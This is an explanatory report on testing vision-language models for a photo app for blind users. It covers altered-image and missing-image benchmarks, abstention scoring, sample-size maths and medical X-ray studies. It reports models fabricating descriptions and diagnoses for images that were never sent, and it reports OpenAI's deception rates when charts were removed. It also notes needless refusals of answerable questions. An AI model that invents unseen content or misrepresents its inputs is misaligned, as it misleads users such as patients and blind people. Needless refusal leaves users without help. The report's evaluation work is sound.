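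Some of these images are also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by keeping most counts small. It has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four, and each question has four answer choices.

| | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
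| People (majority vote of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

A majority vote hides individual mistakes, so one person would probably score lower than 97.5%. But the vote shows that the altered images are clear enough for people to count correctly. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong count for 11.4%. If they were just bad at counting, their errors would be less concentrated on one number. They were also much more likely to give the usual count when the edit removed something than when it added something.

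In ordinary use, the usual count is nearly always right. Almost every dog in the photo app's pictures will have four legs, so a model that assumes four will rarely mislead anyone. The score of 49.5% on altered images is therefore not an estimate of the app's error rate. The score matters most for users who need to know about an exception, such as a missing stair rail or an extra pill in a box.

### Ruling out bad edits

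Image-editing models are prone to the same biases as the models under test. Vo and colleagues report that when they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. If nobody noticed, the answer key would wrongly say five. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 edited counting images passed review, compared with 120 of 135 color edits. Tests of this kind therefore need human review of every image.

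Even a correct edit can give an image an artificial look that affects the answer. The same paper controls for this by having the image model redraw the unaltered scenes too, so both versions come from the same source. If a vision-language model does well on the redrawn originals but badly on the altered images, the artificial look is unlikely to be the reason.

In *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a program rather than an image editor produced 515 of the 687 image pairs, so the exact difference between the images in those pairs is known. The pairs are mostly visual puzzles, such as counting shapes or tracing a path. As a control, the researchers also made edits of the same size to parts of the image that were irrelevant to the answer. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 81% and 40%, so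 many of its changes probably had nothing to do with the evidence.

Another option is to keep the image and change the statement about it. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 9,990 images from the Middle East and North Africa with one true statement and two plausible false ones. In Modern Standard Arabic, Gemma-3-27B accepted 93% of the true statements, and in 30% of those cases it also accepted at least one of the false ones. This method requires no image editing and exposes a model that agrees with everything. But because the image never changes, a model might reject a false statement only because it sounds less likely.

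### Where newer models stand

Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models, including several from 2026. They report the share of pairs that each model gets right and a collapse rate. The collapse rate is the share of pairs with at least one correct answer in which the model gave the same answer to both images.

| | Both images right | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 23.3% | 50.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
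| Grok 4.3 | 52.5% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |

The best 2026 models seldom repeat an answer after the evidence in the image changes, whereas GPT-4o did so about half the time. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest rate of repeated answers (the collapse rate) but got fewer than half of the pairs right, because it often changed its answer to another wrong one. Evaluators therefore need both the collapse rate and the share of pairs answered correctly.

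These results come from showing the two images in separate conversations. When Qwen3.6-Plus saw the second image in the same conversation as the first, its share of correct pairs fell from 80.2% to 49.3%, because it often repeated its first answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share hardly changed. In a photo app, a new image would enter the same conversation whenever a user moved the camera and asked again.

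Progress looks less certain on pictures of familiar things, where a strong expectation can conflict with the image. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy in identifying whether an object was present fell from 97.1% on original images to 57.7% on edited ones, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 99.6% to 31.9%. On industrial images, however, GPT-5 did better on the edited versions, scoring 85.1%, compared with 72.6% on the originals.

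In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models about 499 pictures that defy common sense. Accuracy ranged from 8.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 56.3% for Gemini 2.5. The questions themselves may be hard, since GPT-5.1 scored only 64% on ordinary photos, compared with 26.3% on the strange ones.

Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, is among the newest models tested this way. It scored 47.5% on altered images in *CounterCount*, no better than the average of the 16 models. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off its reasoning and limited its answers to 128 tokens, so it might do better in normal use. But reasoning may not close the gap, since turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average. Warning models that some images had been altered helped about as much.

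On Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 94.0% and GPT-6.2 Sol 93.6%. The benchmark doesn't use pairs of images for which the same question has opposite answers, so these scores don't show whether the models' answers would follow a change in the evidence. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published paired or altered-image results for either model. The photo app's evaluator could test this without editing software by photographing the same dinner table with and without the fork.

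## Testing what the model does when the image cannot answer

The tests with altered images check whether a model's answer depends on what the image shows, but each of those images still contains an answer. The photo app's users will also send pictures that don't. A thumb may cover the dose on a medicine bottle, or the room may be too dark. The upload may also fail, leaving the model with only the words "What does this label say?" In these cases the model should abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the image doesn't show the answer.

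### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Nearly every benchmark question has an answer, so a model loses no points by never abstaining. The usual scoring gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or none. With five options, a random guess earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model that can answer 70 of 100 such questions correctly without guessing scores 70% if it abstains on the other 30. If it guesses on them instead, it scores about 76%, but it also gives about 24 wrong answers that a user can't distinguish from the right ones.

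Training can create the same incentive. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, warns that models may learn to be overconfident because successful attempts earn a high reward.

A scoring rule can remove the incentive by subtracting points for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost λ points and an abstention earn 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

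p − λ(1 − p)

This is more than zero only if

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| ¼ point | 20% |
| 1 point | 50% |
| 3 points | 75% |
| 9 points | 90% |

The quarter-point penalty cancels the benefit of guessing randomly among five options. A model that can rule out one option has a 25% chance of being right, so it would still gain by guessing. For medicine labels, even the nine-point penalty may be too low, because a model would break even with one wrong answer in ten.

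On some tests of factual knowledge, Anthropic subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, a penalty of one point per wrong answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of one set of hard questions correctly and expressed uncertainty about 12.9%. The other 27.0% were wrong, for a net score of 33.1. With a three-point penalty, the same answers would score −20.9, lower than the zero a model would get by never answering. But a model told about the higher penalty might have abstained more often, so evaluators should state the penalty in the prompt.

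The rule also works only if a model can judge how likely it is to be right. When a wrong answer loses three points, a model that is 80% confident should answer. But if such answers are right only 60% of the time, the model loses an average of 0.6 points per answer.

### Questions about images that nobody sent

The simplest unanswerable question is one about an image the model was not given. In a blind run, correct answers to such questions are counted to measure how much the text reveals about the answer. In a missing-image test, any confident answer counts as a failure, even if it is correct.

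Asadi and colleagues built a test of this kind, Phantom-0, with 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, license plates, birds and circuit diagrams. They asked the questions without providing images or additional instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

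The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described the missing image in more than 60% of cases. Asked about a missing crowd photo, Gemini-3-Pro reported exactly 98 people. Asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. For a single model with a rate of 60%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points on the whole test but about 30 on a category of ten questions. The test therefore can't reliably show which kinds of images a given model handles worst.

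The rates rose when the researchers added a type of instruction common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With it, most models answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction is meant to make a model rely on the image, but it also implies that an image was provided.

Mentioning an attachment had a similar effect. The models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat products than through the API, the interface developers use to build apps. When the researchers added a line such as "Number of attachments: 1", that advantage disappeared. The photo app could therefore do worse than a chat product with the same model, especially if it adds "Describe the attached photo" to every request. A false statement about an attachment makes the test harder, but it is realistic because an app may send one after a failed upload.

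### Diagnoses from absent scans

Asadi and colleagues also looked at what a model invents when the image is missing. They asked Gemini-3-Pro for a description and final diagnosis of a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. In each prompt, they told the model that one image was attached, but they attached none. They repeated each request 200 times, changing only the random seed.

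"Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. This may be because medical images in the training data mostly illustrate diseases. Asking for a final diagnosis may also encourage the model to find something wrong. The 200 runs tested one model on five prompts, and they don't show how often it would misread a real scan.

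Inventing a healthy result can be just as dangerous as raising a false alarm, because a patient who would probably see a doctor after a false alarm may not do so after a false all-clear. In reply to a Phantom-0 question about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report saying there was no acute abnormality.

### OpenAI's tests without the charts

OpenAI ran its own missing-image test by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. It counted replies as deceptive if they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI reported that 87% of o3's replies were deceptive, compared with 9% for the thinking version of GPT-5.

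OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were impossible to complete, including questions with missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The low rate may therefore not extend to other kinds of unanswerable questions. On AbstentionBench, which contains underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable questions, GPT-5 abstained on only 53% of the questions where it should have (its recall), compared with 44% for o3.

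Later versions did worse when charts were missing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gave separate results for questions with strict and lenient rules on answer format.

| Deception rate with charts removed | Strict rules | Lenient rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (thinking version) | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking version) | 88.8% | 54% |

A strict rule such as "Only output an integer" leaves no room to say that the chart is missing. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2's rate was higher partly because it gave priority to the required format. GPT-5.1's rate was about the same under strict and lenient rules. The format can't explain the whole difference between the models, because GPT-5.2's rate was 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's even under lenient rules.

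The deception rate in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6% between the same two versions. Missing images are probably rare in that traffic, so a model can become more honest overall while getting much worse at this task.

### Why two missing-image tests can disagree

GPT-5's 9% on CharXiv does not necessarily conflict with the average of over 60% on Phantom-0, because the two figures cover different models and different kinds of questions. The 9% is for GPT-5 with reasoning, while the Phantom-0 average covers several models, some of them running with little or no reasoning. Many Phantom-0 questions are also short and general, such as which bird a photo shows, so a model can easily supply a typical answer. It has less basis for guessing a particular value in a particular chart.

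Different scoring rules can give the same replies very different scores. OpenAI's December report described the CharXiv test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer, while Phantom-0 accepts an answer that expresses doubt. The table applies both rules to 100 hypothetical replies, assuming that Phantom-0's judge follows its instructions literally.

| Reply | Number | Failure under Phantom-0's rule | Failure if any attempted answer counts |
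|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that the image is missing | 40 | No | No |
| Guesses but expresses doubt | 30 | No | Yes |
| Answers confidently | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Declines for another reason, such as medical safety | 10 | Yes | No |

The failure rate is 30% under Phantom-0's rule and 50% under the other, but 20% of replies confidently answer a question about a nonexistent image. Evaluators can avoid this problem by checking a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand and then reporting how many replies fall into each row.

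### Published results for newer models

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 500 prompts that referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model avoided inventing the missing content 93.8% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. It still made something up on 31 prompts. The attachments were not necessarily images, so the result is only indirect evidence about a photo app.

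Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that these models are less likely than previous ones to invent inputs, but its honesty section lists no separate test of missing inputs. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The vision tests in the vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover only requests that the model should refuse for safety reasons. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card's account of OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

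OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a missing-image rate for these models or their successors. The high rates from 2025 may no longer apply, but no public figures show that the problem is solved. The photo app's developer can easily measure the current rate by sending the app's usual prompts to the model without photos.

The app can also use ordinary code to check that a photo has arrived before it calls the model. For systems that combine several models, Asadi and colleagues also suggest comparing each reply with what the model would write without the image, and treating close agreement as a warning. They report that a heart-imaging system that used such checks had a mirage rate of zero without losing diagnostic accuracy. For everyday photos, this comparison could raise false alarms, because a correct description of an ordinary kitchen may closely match an invented one.

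### Images that do not settle the question

A photo can arrive intact and still lack the answer. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with Ghost-100, a set of 800 computer-generated images in eight categories of 100:

- *Text:* the writing is blurred, consists of meaningless symbols or is missing from a blank area.
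- *Time:* the picture contains a clock or a clock-like display, but nobody could read a valid time from it.
- *Objects:* the scene or a person's actions suggest an object that isn't there.

The researchers paired each image with five prompts, ranging from a neutral question to a coercive demand. They measured how often nine open models made an unsupported claim, and a judge model rated from 1 to 5 how confident and specific the claim was.

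Several models almost never claimed to see the absent objects, however insistent the prompt, but often invented text or times. With the most coercive prompts, most models gave a time for nearly every unreadable clock. A low rate of object hallucination is therefore poor evidence that a model won't invent text for a label it can't read. Some models made more unsupported claims under intermediate pressure than under the strongest pressure.

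Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect of the prompts to tone. But a prompt that demands an answer also changes the instruction, like OpenAI's rule to output only an integer, so some models may have answered just because the prompt told them to. An automated check also found that only 717 of the 800 images strictly met the design requirements.

The object category also calls for a different response from the others. If a table has no fork on it, the model should answer "no" to "Is there a fork?", and "I can't tell" would be too cautious. If asked "What color is the fork?" about the same table, the model should point out that there isn't one. If a napkin might be hiding a fork, "I can't tell" is the right answer to the first question.

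Giving models the option to answer "unknown" does not necessarily help. Lan and colleagues covered parts of photos and also let seven models answer "unknown" to POPE's yes/no questions. The table shows how often the models gave that answer.

| | Normal photo | No image | 75% black | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
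| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Molmo-7B | 1% | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 0% | 9% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 0% | 5% | 81% |

"Unknown" is the right answer when there is no image, yet six of the seven models never chose it. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for about 80% of the very noisy photos, so they were able to use the option. They may have learned to associate it with pictures that look damaged rather than with a lack of evidence in general.

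It is harder to judge how often a model should have abstained on the noisy photos. When the models could only answer "yes" or "no" at that noise level, Gemma-3-12B was right 54% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 60%, not far above chance. The other five were right 65% to 75% of the time, so they had somewhat better reason to answer. But four of them almost never chose "unknown", even though all five were wrong on at least a quarter of the questions.

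### Coverage, error rate and needless refusals

A model can avoid every error by never answering. If it replied to every question that it couldn't see an image, its mirage rate on Phantom-0 would be zero, but it would be useless in the photo app. Evaluators therefore need to report coverage, the share of questions the model answers, along with the error rate among those answers.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without images, show how much accuracy alone can leave out. The last three columns can be calculated from the first two.

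| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 54% |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers because it answers almost everything. If one point were deducted for each error, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

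SimpleQA's questions all have answers. An evaluator needs both answerable and unanswerable questions to find out whether a model abstains at the right times. These should preferably come in pairs, such as one question about a sharp photo of a label and one about a blurred photo of the same label. People should confirm that they can read the label in the sharp photo but not in the blurred one. The made-up results below are for 900 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions.

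| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 850 | 700 |
| Answerable: wrong | 40 | 20 |
| Answerable: declined | 10 | 180 |
| Unanswerable: answered | 80 | 10 |
| Unanswerable: declined | 20 | 90 |
| Coverage | 97% | 73% |
| Error rate among answers | 12.4% | 4.1% |

Model B makes a quarter as many errors in total, but it needlessly refuses 20% of the answerable questions, compared with 1% for Model A. Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. If each error loses λ points, A scores 850 − 120λ and B scores 700 − 30λ, so B is better when λ is more than about 1.7. A user who wants to know what is in a holiday photo might prefer A, but B is much safer for reading medicine labels.

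The penalty rule gives every abstention zero points, although some are more useful than others. "The label is out of focus, so try moving the camera back" helps a blind user get the answer, while "I can't help with that" does not. The model can also abstain on only one detail in a longer description, for example by describing the bottle and adding that the dose is unreadable.

If a model gives a confidence level with each answer, the evaluator can withhold answers below a threshold and see how coverage (the share of questions answered) and the error rate among the remaining answers change as the threshold rises. When two models have the same coverage, the one with the lower error rate has confidence levels that better separate its right answers from its wrong ones, or is more accurate overall.

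The error rate also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If that share rose from 10% to 30%, and each model's error rate on each kind of question stayed the same, A's overall error rate would rise from 12.4% to 29% and B's from 4.1% to 7.7%. The evaluator should report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, so that a developer can work out the error rate for a different mix.

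## Testing on the images and tasks of the intended use

The photo app's evaluator now has error rates for answerable and unanswerable questions, but those rates come from test images. The developer's claim is about photos that blind people take at home and the questions they ask about them. The evaluator still has to run the finished app on a sample of those photos and count the errors that matter to users.

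### Everyday images that public tests miss

POPE covers only 80 kinds of object. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a web collection of billions of images for pictures that make a model claim to see an absent object. They covered 380 kinds of object in four steps:

1. For each object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead a VLM but don't contain the object. In a second version of the method, an image generator turns these into pictures and adjusts them until the VLM says "yes" and a separate object detector finds nothing.
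2. Each description or picture retrieves 20 real images from the collection.
3. The software keeps the images for which the VLM says "yes" and the detector finds nothing.
4. Each of these retrieves 50 similar images, to check whether the mistake recurs.

For PaliGemma and two LLaVA-NeXT models, the search found about 950,000 such images in more than 19,000 clusters. Some of the mistakes are easy to understand, such as reporting a cello in pictures of sheet music. Few testers would have thought of others, such as PaliGemma reporting leopards in pictures of beads, or one of the LLaVA-NeXT models reporting a dam in pictures of bare feet. When people checked ten of PaliGemma's images for each object, only 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

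The researchers then built a benchmark, DASH-B, from 1,341 images without the object, which two people had checked, and about as many images with it. The table shows how often four models answered "yes" when asked whether an absent object was in the image.

| | POPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 2.7% | 59.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 5.1% | 55.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.2% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.3% | 23.3% |

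GPT-4o-mini looks worst on POPE and best on DASH-B, though it gave a valid reply for only 77.5% of the POPE images. The DASH-B rates don't estimate how often users would see these errors, because the researchers chose images that two other models had already gotten wrong. But they show that a model with a low error rate on POPE can be wrong about whole categories of ordinary pictures. Searching for images that cause errors is a good way to find weak spots, but measuring how common they are requires a random sample.

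Fine-tuning PaliGemma on images from the search raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4% to 68.0% but lowered its accuracy on POPE from 87.2% to 86.4%, so a developer who tracked only POPE would have rejected the change.

Image quality also affects accuracy. *TableVista* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 answered about 72% of questions about tables correctly in each of four visual styles, but that camera distortions still cause problems for capable models. Most of the photo app's pictures of receipts and letters will have some of these distortions.

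### Different ways to ask the same thing

Users also phrase questions in their own words. In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on TableTest, 4,032 computer-generated images of two objects side by side on a table. All three models could name the objects at least 96% of the time when shown one at a time. The researchers then worded the question about left and right in eight ways. The table shows the results of five wordings for two of the models.

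| Task | Llama 3.2 (11B) | Idefics2 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether A is to the left or the right of B | 98% | 85% |
| Judge a statement true or false | 86% | 95% |
| Pick a true statement from four | 86% | 84% |
| Pick a false statement from four | 44% | 43% |
| Fill in both objects in "The … is to the left of the …" | 26% | 39% |

Two of the four statements are always false, so random guessing would score 50% on the fourth task. An evaluator who used only the first task would have concluded that Llama 3.2 could reliably tell left from right.

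The tasks differ in difficulty as well as wording, since the last one requires the model to name two objects in the right order. But when the researchers replaced the image with two sentences describing the scene, Llama 3.2 filled in both blanks correctly 96% of the time, so the format alone can't explain its 26% score with images. The third model, InstructBLIP, had to complete sentences such as "The blender is to the … of the cupcake". It was right 92% of the time when the sentence began with the object on the left and 12% when it began with the one on the right, about what a model would score if it nearly always wrote "left".

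Newer models may do much better on these tasks. For the photo app, the evaluator should collect users' questions along with their photos and keep the questions in the users' own words.

### Collecting and marking a sample

A test on real inputs might go like this:

1. Define the users, the period and the version of the app, and get permission to use the photos.
2. Draw photos at random from those that users send, including the blurred and badly framed ones.
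3. Add extra photos of rare but important kinds, such as medicine labels.
4. Run them through the finished app with its normal settings.
5. Have at least two people compare every claim in each description with the photo, without knowing which version of the app wrote it. They should also note missed hazards.
6. Grade each error by the harm it could do, on a scale fixed in advance.
7. Report the results for each group of photos and users.

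*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) shows why evaluators should grade whole outputs. Its method reduced some kinds of unsupported content in AI-written X-ray reports, but clinicians still found at least one incorrect or unsupported statement in 20 of 22 reports, compared with all 22 from the original model. Before anyone makes clinical claims, the paper calls for a stricter study with reports in random order, reviewers who don't know each report's source, and rules for settling disagreements.

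Medicine already has scales for rating the harm a model's errors could cause. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had physicians mark the hallucinated passages in a model's answers and grade each from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic).

The sample includes extra photos of rare kinds, so the evaluator has to weight each group's results by its share of actual use. The numbers in this example are made up.

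| | Share of use | Photos tested | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photos of everyday things | 80% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Dark or blurred photos | 17% | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Medicine labels | 3% | 400 | 20 | 5% |

The app made serious errors on 34 of 1,200 test photos, or 2.8%. Weighting the error rate for each type of photo by its share of actual use gives a lower estimate of 1.06% (0.80 × 0.5% + 0.17 × 3% + 0.03 × 5%). Medicine labels make up 3% of use and account for about 14% of the errors, but they account for about 89% of the expected harm if an error on a label does 50 times as much harm as any other error.

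### How many photos are enough

Suppose the app makes a serious error on a share p of photos, and the errors are independent. The probability of testing n photos without finding one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an app makes no serious errors on 300 test photos, the upper bound on its serious error rate is 1%. That supports the claim that serious errors affect fewer than 1% of photos, but not that they never happen. An app that averages one serious error per 1,000 photos would have about a 74% chance of making none on 300 photos. If users send 10,000 photos a day, an error rate just under 1% means nearly 100 serious errors a day.

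A test that finds only a few errors gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), doctors checked 513 X-ray reports that a language model had converted to a standard template, and found unsupported content in five. The observed rate is 1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 2.3%, so a developer with this result could not claim that the true rate is below 2%.

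The more errors an evaluator finds, the larger the sample needed to show that the rate is below 1%.

| Serious errors found | Photos needed for a 95% upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

The evaluator should choose a row before starting, because someone who keeps adding photos until the app passes will approve too many bad apps. A larger sample also makes a good app more likely to pass. An app with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass the 299-photo test about 22% of the time and the 1,049-photo test about 57% of the time.

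These numbers hold only if each photo is a separate piece of evidence. If 300 clean photos come from 30 people, and each person's camera and home largely determine whether the app fails, the test is closer to 30 cases than to 300, and the bound could be as high as 10%. Reviewers also miss errors, and if they notice only 80% of them, the bound for 300 clean photos rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Each subgroup needs its own calculation. If only 30 of the 300 photos show medicine labels, finding no errors on those 30 is still compatible with an error rate of about 10% on medicine labels.

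### Medical exam questions and X-ray reports

Medicine has some of the best evidence on how benchmark results compare with performance in conditions closer to actual use. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) stress-tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question had a short case description and one or more images.

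GPT-5 scored 86.6% on the JAMA questions with the images and 82.9% without them. On the NEJM questions, it scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks also judged JAMA's questions mostly solvable from the text. A hospital choosing a model to read scans should therefore give the JAMA score little weight.

The answer options also affected the results. On 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. The researchers then replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. GPT-5's score rose to 90.9% with the images and fell to 20.0%, the chance level, without them. A doctor reading a scan gets no list of options, so none of these percentages estimates how often the model would name the right diagnosis without one.

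In another test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers take the drop as a sign that models rely on learned associations between images and answers rather than interpreting what they see. But if GPT-5 had ignored the images, it would have kept its original answers and scored at most 17% on the new versions. It must therefore have switched from the old correct answer to the new one on at least 35% of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

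GPT-5 had higher exam scores than GPT-4o but did not write better chest X-ray reports. It scored 14 points higher on NEJM and nearly 17 points higher on JAMA, but its X-ray reports matched radiologists' reports slightly less well on all five automatic measures. On RadGraph F1, which compares the findings in two reports, GPT-5 scored 0.140 and GPT-4o 0.153. These differences are small, and a report can closely match a radiologist's and still contain a dangerous error.

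Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, used doctors' judgments instead. They had five medical VLMs write reports on the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients at a hospital in Seoul. Three chest radiologists then rated these reports and the original ones without knowing who or what had written them.

| | Unacceptable, clinically significant misses | Usable as is or after minor edits | Content that the X-ray could not show |
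|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

The last column covers claims such as a comparison with an earlier scan that the model never received. It doesn't include false findings, such as a collapsed lung in a patient with healthy lungs, so AIRead's 0.3% is not its overall rate of false statements.

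Benchmark scores were a poor guide to the Seoul radiologists' ratings. Gu and colleagues list a RadGraph F1 score of 0.273 for MedVersa on a public X-ray collection, twice MAIRA-2's 0.131, but the radiologists found the two models' reports about equally usable. They also rated the language of Lingshu's reports clear 88.0% of the time, more often than the language of the human reports, even though Lingshu made the most serious misses.

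AIRead's result is evidence that a model can do well on real patients' images. It needs some qualification, because at least one author is affiliated with AIRead's maker and a doctors' strike had increased the radiologists' workload for part of the period. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* gives a discrepancy rate of 3% to 5% for radiologists in general practice, though studies define errors differently. Judged against CT scans, AIRead found 77.8% of the cases of lung opacity (cloudy areas), compared with 60.7% for the radiologists, but it wrongly reported opacity in 29% of the patients without it, compared with 15%. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed pneumonia is compared with an unnecessary follow-up.

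Even 478 patients were too few to estimate precisely how often rare conditions are detected. Only nine had a collapsed lung. AIRead and the radiologists each caught seven of these cases and Lingshu caught none, but the 95% confidence interval for seven out of nine runs from 40% to 97%.

### Verifying news photos

People also use chatbots to check whether news photos are real. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven chatbots on this task (*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). It gave them ten pictures by photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer.

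The chatbots often read the visible clues well, and most could make out blurred signs in a protest photo. But they usually searched using a verbal description of the picture, and the same description can fit many photos. One chatbot mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine. A benchmark of visual recognition would not reveal this weakness, because the task also depends on how the system searches.

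The test is small, since 280 answers about ten photos are far from 280 independent cases. All ten photos were also authentic, so a chatbot that called every picture real would have made no mistakes on that question. A proper test needs AI-generated pictures as well as authentic ones, because chatbots also accept fakes as real. Gemini and Copilot both did so with an AI-generated protest picture, according to an AFP report published by RNZ (2025).

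### When better scores do mean fewer errors

In several of these studies, newer or stronger models also did better on realistic tasks. In the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 got just over a quarter of the photos completely right, more than any other chatbot. Gu and colleagues conclude that even under their stricter conditions, models improved modestly from one generation to the next. On the 175 questions that required an image, GPT-4o scored 46.3% and GPT-5 66.3%.

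Augustin and colleagues found a similar pattern with images that had fooled other models. On average, 56% of these images also fooled the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 18% for the newer Qwen2-VL-72B and 11% for Llama 3.2-VL. The newer models did not achieve this just by answering "no" more often. When the object was present, Qwen2-VL-72B said so 85% of the time, compared with 87% for the LLaVA-NeXT model.

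### What safeguards change

Users depend on the whole system, and other parts of it can prevent or catch the model's errors. For example, models can invent diagnoses for missing scans, but this matters much less if ordinary code confirms that an image has arrived before calling the model. The developer then has to show that the code works when uploads fail. The model or another check still has to handle images that arrive completely black.

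Human review lowers the accuracy that the model itself needs. If the model makes serious errors on a share e of photos, and reviewers catch a share c of those errors, the share of photos with an error that reaches the user is

e × (1 − c)

If reviewers catch 80% of errors, a model that is wrong on 5% of photos would meet the 1% limit. The evaluator has to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch using this model's own errors, with the reviewers working under normal time pressure.

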